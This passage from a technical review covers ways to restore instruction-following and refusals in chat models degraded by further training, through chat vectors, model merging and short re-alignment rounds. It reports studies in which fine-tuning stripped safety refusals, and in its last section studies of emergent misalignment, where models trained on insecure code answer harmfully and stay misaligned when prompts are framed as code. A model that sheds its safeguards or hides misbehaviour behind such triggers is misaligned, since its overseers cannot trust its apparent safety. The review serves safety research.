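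Other skills got worse, mainly in the smaller model. It lost 9 points on a programming test, 7 on math problems in several languages and 11 on a test of software tool use. The larger model lost 1, 0 and 4 points on the same tests. A team that checked only IFEval would have missed these losses.

### Reusing a vector on another version

Developers often release a new base model before outsiders can repeat their post-training on it. Jindal and colleagues tested whether the chat vector from one version works on another. The table uses the strictest IFEval score, and the last column gives the transferred gain as a share of the gain from the model's own post-training.

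| Base model | Source of the vector | Base score | Score with the vector | Score of its own chat version | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 | 9.06 | 37.52 | 35.30 | 108% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3 | 7.02 | 29.39 | 35.49 | 79% |
| Qwen 2 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 | 14.05 | 14.23 | 15.71 | 11% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2 | 17.65 | 18.85 | 22.04 | 27% |

Transfer was strong in both directions for Llama but weak for Qwen. The 11% for Qwen 2 comes from a single extra prompt out of 541.

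The weights of Qwen 2 and Qwen 2.5 being too far apart is a likelier explanation than small model size, which Jindal and colleagues suggest. Sarasua and colleagues' Llama model has only 1 billion weights, yet it kept 45 of its 49 points on English instructions after they rebuilt it from a Basque-trained base model. *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (2025) reports that transfer works best when two versions are *linearly connected*, meaning that models on the straight line between them in weight space also perform well. Checking whether the two Qwen versions are linearly connected would require no training.

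The vector also improved a model that already had some chat training. DocChat is a version of Llama 3 fine-tuned to answer questions about documents. Its IFEval score rose from 20.9% to 32.9% with Llama 3's vector and to 39.7% with Llama 3.1's.

Cao and colleagues at Meta added Llama 3's chat vector to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model. The resulting model averaged about 95% of the official Llama 3.1 chat model's scores. This overstates the vector's effect, because the base model already did well on some of the tests. On the 11 tests with a base model score, adding the vector produced 88% as much improvement as official post-training.

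The new model gained the older chat model's skills, but an old vector can't add skills that the developer introduced in later post-training. On a set of hard math problems, the new model scored 49.8%, close to the Llama 3 chat model's 50.0%, while the official Llama 3.1 chat model scored 66.2%.

Cao and colleagues also found that simple addition predicts the scores well. If f is a model's score on a test, then

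f(new base + old vector) ≈ f(new base) + f(old chat) − f(old base)

This formula accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the real scores. But some tests are much harder than others, so any formula that gets each test's difficulty roughly right will explain most of the variation.

Cao and colleagues found that performance changed little between α = 0.5 and α = 1.5, and usually peaked near 1. This seems to contradict the Chinese results, where halving the vector did great damage. But the models they tested had not been trained in a new language, and their benchmarks measured ability and instruction-following, not refusals. Restoring safety may take more of the vector than restoring ability does.

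Reusing vectors could save small language communities a lot of work. In *Merge and Conquer*, Valero, Ribalta i Albado and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 base models on roughly 3.5 billion tokens each of Basque, Galician, Catalan and Spanish, with a little English mixed in. They then merged the trained models with the official chat models. They report that the merged models followed instructions in the new languages, and that one model could gain several languages at once. If a developer later releases a better chat model built on the same base, the team only has to repeat the merge.

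### Vectors from reasoning models

Many newer chat models learn through reinforcement learning to reason at length before they answer. In *Reasoning Vectors*, Zbeeb, Hammoud and Ghanem (2025) tried to isolate that part of post-training. They took two versions of Qwen2.5 trained on the same grade-school math problems, one by supervised fine-tuning and one by reinforcement learning, and subtracted the first from the second. They then added the difference to the official chat model.

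Adding the vector raised accuracy on GSM8K modestly, from 45.1% to 47.7% for the model with 1.5 billion weights and from 55.3% to 58.9% for the one with 7 billion. The paper highlights gains of about 5 points, but these include the effect of adding "Think step by step" to the prompt, an instruction the original chat model didn't get. Subtracting the vector from the smaller model lowered its accuracy to 33.4%. All the results come from single runs.

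*Enhancing Japanese Large Language Models with Reasoning Vectors* (Oguchi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger effect in a Japanese model with 32 billion weights. With a reasoning vector from a related model, it solved 10 of 30 hard competition problems in Japanese, up from 4. But the evaluation counted a reply as correct if the right number appeared anywhere in it. Long calculations contain more numbers, so some of the improvement may come from chance matches.

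In the most recent of these projects, adding the vectors of reasoning models had mixed results. In *CantoneseLLM v2*, Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen3 base models on 784 million tokens, mostly Cantonese and other text related to Hong Kong, then added the vectors of Qwen3's reasoning versions. On a multiple-choice benchmark for Hong Kong, the model with 8 billion weights scored 3.2% higher in relative terms than the official version, while the model with 30 billion scored 2.5% lower. Most of that loss was on English questions, where the model had trouble ending about 4% of its replies.

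The models also had a language problem that multiple-choice scores did not reveal. In a sample math question, the smaller model reasoned in Simplified Chinese, as did the official version from which the vector was taken. The larger one began in Cantonese and drifted toward Mandarin wording. Both got the right answer. Cheng and colleagues eventually got the models to reason in Cantonese through reinforcement learning that rewarded the right language and script, so the vector replaced only part of the post-training.

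### What the method requires

The chat vector and the model it is added to must come from the same pretrained ancestor. Separately pretrained networks can do the same job with different internal arrangements, so a change that makes one more helpful may have no useful effect on the other. *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* (2025) notes that task arithmetic usually assumes a shared starting point and explores ways to transfer vectors without one.

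Zbeeb and colleagues justify the requirement with a property called linear mode connectivity. If two models A and B come from the same starting point, every mixture of their weights should have a loss L that is at most slightly higher than that of the worse model:

L(λθ_A + (1 − λ)θ_B) ≤ max(L(θ_A), L(θ_B)) + ε, for λ between 0 and 1

This makes the method plausible but doesn't prove it will work, because the inequality covers only the straight line between the two models. The base model, the chat model and the trained base model are three corners of a parallelogram. Adding the full chat vector to the trained base model gives the fourth corner, which isn't on a line between any two of them.

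The developer must also have released the base weights, which rules out models such as gpt-oss. *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* (2026) describes a way around this that uses a different pair of models as teachers. It generates text by favoring tokens that the teacher's chat version finds more likely than its base version does. For a small chat vector, this preference for a token v is approximately

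log P_chat(v) − log P_base(v) ≈ τ · ∇log P_base(v)

The generated text therefore carries some of the effect of the teacher's chat vector, and a team can use it to train a model of any size or design. Unlike adding the chat vector directly, this method requires a round of training.

Finally, the vocabularies must match. Teams that adapt a model to a new language often add tokens for it, which gives the model's first and last layers more rows than the chat vector has. For Breeze, a Chinese version of Mistral 7B, Huang and colleagues left out those two layers and added the rest of Mistral's chat vector at half strength. The result scored 7.77 for answer quality, compared with 7.34 for Breeze's own chat version. This workaround might be riskier for models whose chat template relies on special tokens, because it also discards the changes post-training made to those layers for these tokens.

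## Can an eroded chat model be repaired by merging it with the original?

Merging an eroded chat model with its original can restore much of the behavior it lost, but usually removes some of what it learned from the new training. The method requires only the chat model from before and after that training, so it also works for models like gpt-oss that have no public base version. *Model Merging* (2026), an overview of the field, describes this repair as common in practice but perhaps less systematically studied than other uses of merging. Almost all the evidence on safety comes from fine-tuning, not from training on raw text.

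### Averaging the two models

The simplest merge is *linear interpolation*, a weighted average of the two models:

θ_merged = (1 − α) · θ_chat + α · θ_trained

Here θ_trained is the chat model after continued pretraining, and the merge coefficient α is its share of the mix. Rearranging the formula gives

θ_merged = θ_chat + α · (θ_trained − θ_chat)

Averaging the eroded model with the original undoes the same fraction of the new training's change to every weight. A common variant called SLERP (spherical linear interpolation) follows an arc between the two models instead of a straight line. The weight vectors of two versions of one model usually point in nearly the same direction, so the arc is almost straight.

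*BioMistral* (2024) is an early example of such a merge. Its developers trained the chat version of Mistral 7B on biomedical text, then merged the result with the original in equal parts. On medical multiple-choice tests, the version merged by spherical interpolation (SLERP) was on average 5.1% more accurate than the biomedical model. Merging improved the model even in its new field, perhaps because exam questions test reading and reasoning as well as medicine. *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (2026) applies the same repair to newer medical models built from Mistral and Qwen chat models.

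Merging, like adding a chat vector, is harder when the new training has changed the vocabulary. Yamaguchi and colleagues had added tokens for each new language, so they merged only the layers that don't depend on the vocabulary. They then copied the original model's weights for the special chat tokens into the new model.

### Choosing changes weight by weight

A plain average treats important and accidental weight changes the same way. In *TIES-Merging*, Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023) proposed a more selective method that starts from each model's changes relative to a shared ancestor, here the base model.

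1. Trim: keep only the largest changes in each model and set the rest to zero.
2. Choose a sign: for each weight, add up the remaining changes and take the sign of the total.
3. Merge: average only the nonzero changes that have the chosen sign.

The method multiplies these averages by a coefficient, often 1, and adds them to the base model. In this invented example with three weights, trimming keeps the two largest changes in each model.

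| Weight | Change in chat model | Change in eroded model | After trimming | Chosen sign | TIES | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.6 | +0.4 | +0.6 and +0.4 | + | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| 2 | +0.5 | −0.3 | +0.5 and −0.3 | + | +0.5 | +0.1 |
| 3 | +0.1 | −0.2 | 0 and 0 | none | 0 | −0.05 |

The new training had reversed the change that post-training made to weight 2. TIES restores that change in full, while the plain average restores only part of it. But with only two models, TIES always keeps the larger of two conflicting changes, so if the eroded model's change had been −0.7, TIES would have kept it and discarded the chat model's value.

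Yadav and colleagues found that, in models fine-tuned for eleven tasks, keeping only the largest 20% of the weight changes worked about as well as keeping all of them. They designed TIES to combine models fine-tuned on different tasks. Conflicts between changes become more frequent as more models are merged, so TIES may help less with just two. In the BioMistral tests, the TIES merge beat the biomedical model by only 0.8%.

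TIES also loses its main advantage when there is no public base model. The original chat model then has to serve as the ancestor, which leaves only one set of changes. *Training-Free Mitigation of Language Reasoning Degradation After Multimodal Instruction Tuning* (2024) notes that choosing a sign does nothing in that case. TIES then only trims the changes made by the new training and scales them down.

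### A 70-billion-weight model for securities filings

Siriwardhana, McQuade and colleagues (2024) tried this repair on a much larger model in *Domain Adaptation of Llama3-70B-Instruct through Continual Pre-Training and Model Merging*. Their company, Arcee AI, wanted a chat assistant for public companies' filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, such as annual reports and records of insider trading. They planned to train the chat version of Llama 3 70B on 70 billion tokens of filings, with 1 billion tokens of general text mixed in. The published results come from a checkpoint after 20 billion tokens, 20 times as much text as the largest Samsung run used.

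They merged this checkpoint with the original chat model using TIES, with the Llama 3 base model as the ancestor. They kept the largest 75% of the checkpoint's changes and gave it less weight in the first and last layers than in the middle ones. The paper reports the scores in charts and prose.

| Test | After training on filings, compared with the original | After merging |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the text of filings | Better | Slightly worse again, but still better than the original |
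| Telling premises from claims in financial text | Much better, nearly perfect | Somewhat worse again, but still well above the original |
| ConvFinQA, numerical questions about finance | Better | Better still |
| TAT-QA, questions about tables and text | No clear gain | Clearly better |
| Summarizing financial text | About the same | About the same |
| Four general test suites | Worse on all four | Much of the loss recovered |

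Siriwardhana and colleagues write that merging brought back general abilities only "up to certain levels", and they suggest more fine-tuning and preference optimization to restore the rest.

Oddly, training on filings also made the model better at predicting general text, including code and Wikipedia articles. The researchers suggest that this could be due to the nature of the filings. Post-training may also have made the model worse at predicting raw text, and training on almost any raw text would reverse this. This explanation would fit the drift toward the base model that Padmanabhan and colleagues found in smaller models.

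Siriwardhana and colleagues report no tests of refusals, false refusals or toxicity. Their closest test is TruthfulQA, one of the four general suites. The paper concludes that merging can improve instruction-following, but they didn't run IFEval, and the charts the paper cites cover only text prediction, financial tasks and general ability. Arcee's *Llama-3-SEC-Base*, the public description of the merged model, lists the same kinds of tests and points users to a separate, fine-tuned version for chat. It is therefore unknown how much of Llama 3's safety behavior survived the training or came back with the merge.

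### What moving back costs

Some simple algebra shows why a repair tends to remove new knowledge. Suppose the eroded model learned the full change δ that the same text would have made to the base model, but kept only a fraction r of the chat vector τ. The curvature model makes the same assumption for each direction in weight space. Then

θ_trained = θ_base + δ + r · τ

θ_merged = θ_base + α · δ + (1 − α(1 − r)) · τ

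If half of the chat vector survived the training, different mixes would contain these shares of each change:

| Trained model's share, α | New learning kept | Chat vector present |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 80% | 80% | 60% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 20% | 20% | 90% |
| 0% | 0% | 100% |

In this example, merging loses 20 points of new learning for every 10 points of the chat vector it recovers. Under the same assumptions, giving the base model the same training and then adding the chat vector would keep all of the new learning and all of the chat vector, so merging looks like the weaker choice for a team that has the base weights and can afford to repeat the training.

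Test scores don't have to follow these percentages, since a model may need only part of a weight change to perform well. In *Merging Continual Pretraining Models for Domain-Specialized LLMs*, Ueda, Portet and colleagues (2025) merged finance, math and Japanese versions of Llama 3 8B, each with the original base model. On 18 financial tasks, every merge scored higher on average than the mean of its two parents, and the best finance and math merges also beat their better parent on average. But Ueda and colleagues picked the best of nine settings by score, which favors the merges. They also started from a base model, so there was no chat behavior to restore.

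How much of the original model to include in the merge depends on the project. After instruction tuning their Tajik chatbot, the makers of *Soro* merged it with Google's Gemma 3 chat model, and the best mix was about 20% Gemma and 80% Tajik model. *Countering Catastrophic Forgetting of Large Language Models for Better Instruction Following* (2026) describes a version of Llama trained on 166 billion tokens of clinical text. Its developers searched for merges with the Llama 3.1 chat model that balanced medical knowledge against IFEval scores, then fine-tuned those merges for hospital tasks.

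A merged model's safety also depends on how much of each parent it contains. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports merges of two chat models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B, each with its base model. As the base model's share grew, safety scores on ToxiGen fell until they leveled off near the base model's. But scores on a test of hazardous knowledge barely changed, staying between 60% and 62% for Qwen.

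### Averaging a new language into a chat model

Valero and colleagues also averaged models, but they trained the base model on each new language and then averaged it with the official chat model, so the chat model was never trained on raw text. Their best setting gives the language-trained model a weight of 1. The weights in the paper's formula must sum to 1, which would give the chat model a weight of 0, so the reported weights are probably relative, meaning equal parts of each model.

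The table gives each chat model's score in percent, then its score after merging with the model for that language. The instruction scores come from translated versions of IFEval, with each instruction graded separately under strict scoring.

| Model | Test | Basque | Galician | Catalan | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Multiple choice | 49.3 → 58.4 | 60.1 → 63.9 | 61.6 → 64.0 | 68.2 → 68.9 |
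| | Instructions | 40.2 → 40.0 | 58.7 → 47.9 | 52.0 → 47.0 | 63.8 → 50.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | Multiple choice | 44.1 → 55.8 | 56.5 → 58.8 | 59.4 → 62.7 | 64.0 → 65.9 |
| | Instructions | 54.1 → 43.4 | 76.0 → 63.1 | 74.6 → 59.5 | 80.7 → 66.8 |
| Qwen3 14B | Multiple choice | 52.1 → 63.3 | 62.4 → 66.3 | 62.1 → 66.8 | 67.9 → 70.0 |
| | Instructions | 62.8 → 61.4 | 79.0 → 65.8 | 76.8 → 66.0 | 82.9 → 71.4 |

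All twelve merges scored higher on multiple-choice questions and lower on instruction-following, though Llama's drop in Basque is too small to be meaningful. The gains were largest in Basque, where the original models were weakest. In Spanish, Llama gained less than one point on multiple choice and lost nearly 14 on instruction-following.

Averaging may itself be responsible for some of the loss, because it halves both the language training and the chat vector:

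½ (θ_continued + θ_chat) = θ_base + ½ δ + ½ τ

Task arithmetic adds the changes and doesn't have to halve them. With it, Qwen3 8B followed 72.7% of instructions on average across the four languages, compared with 58.2% for plain averaging and 71.3% for the original chat model. But the two methods were nearly equal for Llama, at 45.6% and 46.2%, so halving can't be the whole explanation.

Some merges failed badly. A method called Breadcrumbs, which discards both the smallest and the largest changes, left Llama almost unable to translate into Galician or Catalan. It scored 0.2 on Galician translation, compared with 28.9 for plain averaging, but still scored 61.2% on Galician multiple-choice questions, slightly above the original chat model. Merging all four languages into one Llama model worked but produced smaller gains. That model scored 51.7% on the Basque questions, closer to the original's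 49.3% than to the Basque-only merge's 58.4%.

Valero and colleagues didn't test refusals.

### Restoring safety after fine-tuning

The best evidence that merging can restore refusals comes from Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*. They fine-tuned chat models on harmless examples using LoRA adapters, then averaged each fine-tuned model with the original. The table shows their results for Llama 3 8B. The original chat model gave harmful answers to 1.2% of 330 harmful requests. The task scores are out of 100, but they can't be compared between rows because they use different measures.

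| New task | Task score, original | Task score, fine-tuned | Task score, merged | Harmful answers, fine-tuned (%) | Harmful answers, merged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 61.3 | 67.8 | 69.2 | 12.4 | 6.4 |
| Medical advice | 52.4 | 57.1 | 57.4 | 38.9 | 4.1 |
| Code | 71.6 | 74.2 | 75.3 | 11.7 | 4.3 |
| Use of software tools | 89.8 | 89.9 | 92.7 | 3.5 | 2.4 |

Merging removed between 45% and 92% of the increase in harmful answers. It also raised every task score, so the model lost none of its new skill. IFEval scores, which had dropped most after the reasoning and medical training, returned close to their original level. The benefit was smaller in other models. In Qwen2.5 7B, medical training raised the rate of harmful answers from 9.1% to 12.4%, and merging lowered it only to 11.1%.

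Farn and colleagues chose α by performance on the new task, which can compromise safety. When they merged the medical Llama model with SLERP instead, its task score was slightly higher, at 57.9, but it gave harmful answers to 24.3% of the requests. The likely cause is a different choice of α, since SLERP and plain averaging should otherwise give similar models. A team would catch this problem by including harmful requests in the tests it uses to choose α.

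*SafeMERGE* (2025) merges only selected layers with a safety-tuned model and reports a better balance between safety and task performance than other defenses. Anyone using the method has to train the safety-tuned model first, but can reuse it for many tasks.

Morrison, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Merge to Learn*, used merging to add refusals to a model that had little safety training. They trained a general chat model from Llama 2 7B on 275,000 instructions, after removing refusals, the science examples and many of the coding examples. They then compared three ways of adding refusal, science and coding skills. The first two were to continue fine-tuning the chat model and to repeat its training with the new examples mixed in. The third, merging, was to train the base model on each skill separately and add the resulting weight changes to the chat model.

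| Model | General skills | Safety | Harmless but alarming prompts answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 49.9 | 50.3 | 99.2 |
| Continued fine-tuning | 40.3 | 99.8 | 16.0 |
| Repeated training | 50.1 | 95.0 | 37.2 |
| Added weight changes | 51.1 | 84.0 | 93.2 |

Continued fine-tuning produced a nearly perfect safety score, but the model refused most harmless questions that sounded dangerous. Adding the weight changes instead avoided most of these false refusals but gave a lower safety score. It also failed to teach the model science, and the model's science score fell slightly, from 27.8 to 26.6.

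Scaling a change by a coefficient below 1 worked better than adding it at full strength. As a rule of thumb, Morrison and colleagues suggest setting the coefficient to the number of new examples divided by the number of general ones, which gives about 0.24 for their 66,000 safety examples.

Farn's and Morrison's teams both studied fine-tuning on instructions and replies, so their results may not carry over to a chat model eroded by billions of tokens of raw text. Ueda and colleagues found that continued pretraining moves a model's weights further than fine-tuning does, and warned that this can make merged changes interfere with each other.

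### Adding the full chat vector to an eroded model

A team with the base weights might be tempted to add the chat vector directly to the eroded chat model. This would overshoot, because the model still contains a fraction r of the vector:

θ_trained + τ = θ_base + δ + (1 + r) · τ

If half of the vector survived, adding all of it would give the new model 150% of it. A coefficient of 1 − r, where r is the fraction that survived, would restore exactly 100%, but r may differ from one direction in weight space to another. In the curvature model's example at t = 3, adding the full vector would leave the model with 105% of it in the steep direction and 197% in the shallow one. Adding half would leave too little in the steep direction (55%) and too much in the shallow one (147%).

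It's unclear how much harm an overshoot would do. The base models that Cao and colleagues tested tolerated a coefficient of 1.5, so a moderate excess may be harmless for some skills. Valero and colleagues found that Llama merges made by task arithmetic typically collapsed once the coefficient reached about 1.5. But they were increasing the weight of the language training, so their result shows that too large a change can break a model, but not that too much of the chat vector would. An oversized chat vector might also cause more false refusals or more replies in English.

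Linear interpolation can't overshoot in this way because, with α between 0 and 1, every weight stays between its values in the eroded and original models.

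## Can a short round of retraining bring the behavior back?

A short round of retraining often restores lost behavior, sometimes in only a minute or two. But almost all the evidence comes from models damaged by fine-tuning rather than further pretraining. The closest experiment with raw documents measured instruction-following but not refusals, and its training mix already contained chat data.

This kind of *re-alignment* needs no base weights, so it suits a team that has only the eroded chat model. Unlike merging, it also doesn't deliberately undo part of the new training.

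### What a fast recovery can show

Post-training can take hundreds of thousands of examples. If an eroded model regains its behavior after ten, the behavior may have been suppressed rather than erased, since ten examples seem too few to teach all of it again.

But a model can easily learn some behaviors it never had before. The Llama 2 base model, which has had no safety training, refuses almost every harmful request when its reply begins with an apology. A model that only has to learn to begin its replies this way may need very few examples, whether or not it was ever safe.

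A relearning test therefore needs a control model that never had the behavior and receives the same updates. For a chat model whose behavior was eroded by training on raw text, the natural control is its base model trained on the same text. These invented scores show why the control matters.

| Model | Before the short round | After, if the behavior had survived | After, if the behavior is just easy to learn |
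|---|---|---|---|
| Eroded chat model | 40 | 68 | 68 |
| Base model trained on the same text | 15 | 22 | 66 |

The chat model's recovery is identical in both cases, so only a comparison with the control can distinguish them. Comparing how many examples each model needs to reach the same score is also useful, because the two models start from different scores.

### Forgotten answers that came back

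Zheng and colleagues tested relearning in the model that had learned invented biographies and then stopped answering questions about them while it was trained on new people. They saved copies of the model along the way, trained each copy for one pass over half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half.

Copies of the model saved during the first 150 steps of the new training recovered to nearly 100%, and a copy saved at the end recovered to 96%. The retraining questions contained none of the facts in the test.

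The researchers also retrained copies saved during the original pretraining. A copy that hadn't yet learned the biographies should still score near zero after retraining, which makes it a control for the facts but not for the skill of answering questions. Half of the old task covers about 50,000 people, probably enough to teach that skill from scratch to any model that knows the facts. So the test shows that the facts survived, but not that the link between question and answer did.

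To see where the damage happened, Zheng and colleagues compared the weight changes from different phases of training. For each weight matrix, they found the main directions of change in two phases and measured the angle between them. An angle near zero means both phases changed the matrix in the same directions, and an angle near 90 degrees means the directions were unrelated. After the first 150 steps, the new training differed most from the earlier question training in the bottom layers, which process the text first. Shifts in the model's internal representations also seemed to start there and spread upward.

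For a simplified network of L linear layers, the researchers proved a limit on how far such changes can move the output:

shift in output ≤ L · ε · (1 + δ)^(L−1) · ‖X₀‖

Here ε is the largest change to any layer, δ is the largest size of any layer's original weights, and X₀ is the input. Training fewer layers lowers the maximum possible shift, which motivated freezing the bottom layers.

Freezing the bottom seven layers and stopping training once the model had learned the new people left accuracy on the old questions at 44% instead of 11%. Among competing methods that stored no old data and learned the new people equally well, the best reached 23%. Freezing still lost more than half of the old accuracy, while replaying a fifth of the old questions during training kept accuracy at 77%.

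Freezing layers had mixed results on real models. Llama 3 8B's chat version, trained on eight tasks in turn, had an average score of 53.2 with its bottom three layers frozen and 47.4 without freezing. But when the training was meant to add new facts to the same model, freezing those layers cut its success rate from 62.5% to 53.8%. That is discouraging for continued pretraining, which usually aims to teach new facts. In Li and Lee's Chinese experiment, freezing the first ten layers left Llama 2 slightly more toxic than freezing nothing.

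In the eight-task run, accuracy on an earlier task sometimes dropped to zero and then rebounded while the model trained on a later one. The later tasks can't have retaught the earlier one directly, but they may have restored a shared answer format.

### A reasoning skill restored in five updates

Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*, measured recovery update by update. Sheikh trained one copy of a Qwen3.5 base model with 9 billion weights on 579 worked math solutions, repeating each about eight times, and a comparison copy on 4,480 different solutions, using each once. Both copies then solved about 95% of 221 held-out competition problems.

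Twenty updates of ordinary instruction tuning, at three times the earlier learning rate, lowered the first copy's score to 59.3%, while the comparison copy stayed at 94.7%. Twenty updates on puzzles with answers but no reasoning lowered the first copy's score to 22.5%. Another copy, which had seen the same few problems but with a new solution each time, was unharmed, so the fragility came from repeating the same texts. Sheikh began every test reply with the marker that starts the model's reasoning, so the lower scores can't be explained simply by the model no longer starting to reason on its own.

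Sheikh then trained the broken models on correct solutions to new problems, 32 per update. Two of these models had originally learned from a stronger model's solutions instead of their own. Scores are percentages of problems solved.

| Original solutions | Training that broke the model | Before repair | 1 update | 2 updates | 5 updates | 20 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | Instructions | 59.3 | 84.7 | 90.3 | 93.9 | 94.3 |
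| The model's own | Bare answers | 22.5 | 51.0 | 79.5 | 92.8 | 93.3 |
| A stronger model's | Instructions | 33.7 | 76.4 | 87.1 | 93.1 | 93.3 |
| A stronger model's | Bare answers | 1.1 | 21.6 | 70.5 | 91.5 | 93.0 |

Sheikh expresses the recovery after k updates as a share of the gap to the comparison copy:

Rₖ = (score after k updates − score before repair) / (comparison score − score before repair)

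For the first row, R₅ is (93.9 − 59.3) / (94.7 − 59.3), or 98%. The five updates used only 160 examples. Recovery was slower after the bare-answer training, and one model was at just 21.6% after its first repair update. Even so, five updates closed at least 96% of the gap in every case.

Prompting worked much less well. When a model stopped early, Sheikh added the word "Wait" and let it continue. This recovered 41% of the first copy's extra loss after the instruction training and 6.5% after the bare answers.

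Training on math might teach math, so Sheikh also tried 640 replies to chat prompts from non-math sources. The replies showed the model how to reason before answering but contained almost no mathematics. Twenty updates on them brought the first copy back to 94.0% after the instruction training and 92.3% after the bare answers. This is the best evidence here for suppression, because such replies are unlikely to have taught competition math.

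The comparison copy also received the math updates, and its score moved by no more than 0.6 points, which shows that the updates don't raise the score of an intact model. There was no control with a model that never had the skill. That would have been hard to arrange because the base model already solved 94.7% of the problems before any of this training.

The experiment is also an easy case for recovery because Sheikh trained only LoRA adapters, leaving the original weights, which already contained the skill, unchanged. When continued pretraining updates all the weights, the model keeps no intact copy of the originals.

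Sheikh did teach the model one new procedure, multiplying five-digit numbers in base 7 within a limited number of tokens. The base model solved 0.2% of these problems, and the best of the trained copies solved 66.3%. After the harsher round of instruction tuning, no copy solved more than 0.5%. A relearning test with the base model as the control would have been especially informative here, but Sheikh didn't run one.

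### Refusals restored by one example

Refusals can return even faster. Zheng and colleagues removed refusals from Llama 2's chat model with a very small amount of targeted training, then restored nearly all of them with ten examples of refusing.

In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) reduced the repair to one example, which paired a general question about getting around security with a polite refusal. They trained each damaged model on it ten times. The table shows the share of 330 harmful requests that drew an unsafe answer before fine-tuning on harmless dialogue summaries, after that fine-tuning, and after the repair.

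| Chat model | Original (%) | After fine-tuning (%) | After one refusal example (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5 | 30.9 | 0.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6 | 45.2 | 18.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1 | 33.9 | 10.3 |

The quality of the summaries barely changed. Results were similar after fine-tuning on math problems and database queries.

All three models ended up safer than they were originally. Restoring old refusals can't explain this by itself, so the example must also have taught the models to refuse requests they used to answer. It is unknown how much of the remaining improvement was new learning, because every model in the main experiments had been through safety training. Giving the same example to a base model would provide the missing control.

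Zhang and colleagues explain the fast recovery by looking at the gradients of refusal examples. In the four open models they examined, 20 directions accounted for 86% to 95% of the squared size of a refusal's gradient. Some of this is automatic, since the gradient of one short text can't have more independent directions in a weight matrix than the text has tokens. It is more informative that the gradient of a single general refusal overlapped strongly with the average gradient over the whole set of safety examples, scoring 0.75 to 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1. Different refusals apparently change the weights in much the same way. That makes refusing easy to teach, so fast recovery doesn't necessarily show that the original behavior survived.

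In a more heavily damaged Llama 2 model, retraining on general refusals cut unsafe answers to almost zero, but some refusals about a specific topic left more than 15% of answers unsafe. The researchers chose their example by searching 256 candidates, so a randomly picked refusal might do worse. Adding more examples improved safety little and noticeably lowered scores on the new task.

The reported measures of usefulness are task scores, MMLU and a set of 80 general questions. They would reveal a model that refuses everything, but probably not one that has started to refuse harmless questions that sound alarming.

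### After training on raw documents

The nearest test of re-alignment after document training is the company assistant that Thinking Machines built from Qwen3-8B. Besides the version trained on documents alone, the company made one from a mix of 70% documents and 30% chat data, then repaired it with *on-policy distillation*. The damaged model writes replies to ordinary chat prompts, and the original chat model assigns a probability to every token in them. Training lowers the average of

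log P_new(x) − log P_chat(x)

over the tokens x that the damaged model wrote. The average is large when the damaged model is confident in tokens that the original would rarely have chosen. Unlike ordinary fine-tuning, this corrects the model on its own mistakes.

| Qwen3-8B version | Questions about the company (%) | IFEval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 18 | 85 |
| Documents only | 43 | 45 |
| Documents and chat data | 36 | 79 |
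| Documents and chat data, then distillation | 41 | 83 |

Distillation recovered four of the six lost IFEval points and improved the model's knowledge of the company, even though the repair used no company documents. But the chat data had already prevented most of the damage. Thinking Machines reports no repair of the documents-only model, which had lost 40 points. It also doesn't say how many prompts the repair needed or report any refusal rates.

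If distillation restored the behavior quickly, that would be weak evidence that the behavior had survived. In another experiment in the same article, the company trained the Qwen3-8B base model on math with reinforcement learning, then distilled the result into a fresh copy of the base model. The fresh copy matched its teacher in fewer than ten updates, while reinforcement learning had needed 70. Because the fresh copy had never been trained with reinforcement learning, distillation could not have been recovering anything except what pretraining had left.

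Ordinary supervised fine-tuning may be a poor way to restore instruction-following. Thinking Machines fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on the model's own replies, which should have changed almost nothing, but its IFEval score fell at every practical learning rate. The company suggests that each small batch differs by chance from the model's average behavior, so training on it shifts the weights slightly. The stored replies would then no longer quite match what the model would write, and the errors would build up.

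No published study seems to have trained a chat model and a base model on the same raw text alone, given both the same short round of re-alignment, and compared the results. The Traditional Chinese experiments by Huang and colleagues come closest. The base and chat versions of Llama 2 received the same further pretraining and the same fine-tuning, but the fine-tuning used 80,000 examples, which is not a short round. The two versions ended up with similar answer quality, but the one that started as a chat model was much safer.

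If we treat this result as a control for relearning, it suggests that the model may have newly learned to give good answers during a short round of retraining, while its safety behavior is more likely to have survived the further pretraining.

### What a short round may miss

A repaired model can pass the usual tests and still misbehave in situations that resemble its earlier training. The clearest example comes from *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on small amounts of harmless data can reverse the effect, even when the data has nothing to do with values or safety.

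Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested such repairs with prompts that contained hints of the bad training data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 helpful and harmless replies. The repaired models could appear aligned on the standard questions, but even after 10,000 replies they gave misaligned answers when asked to answer in the form of program code.

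A related experiment shows the size of this blind spot most clearly. Dubiński and colleagues mixed the two kinds of data from the start. When 20% of the mix was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of the standard questions, but to 22.3% of the same questions in the code-like format.

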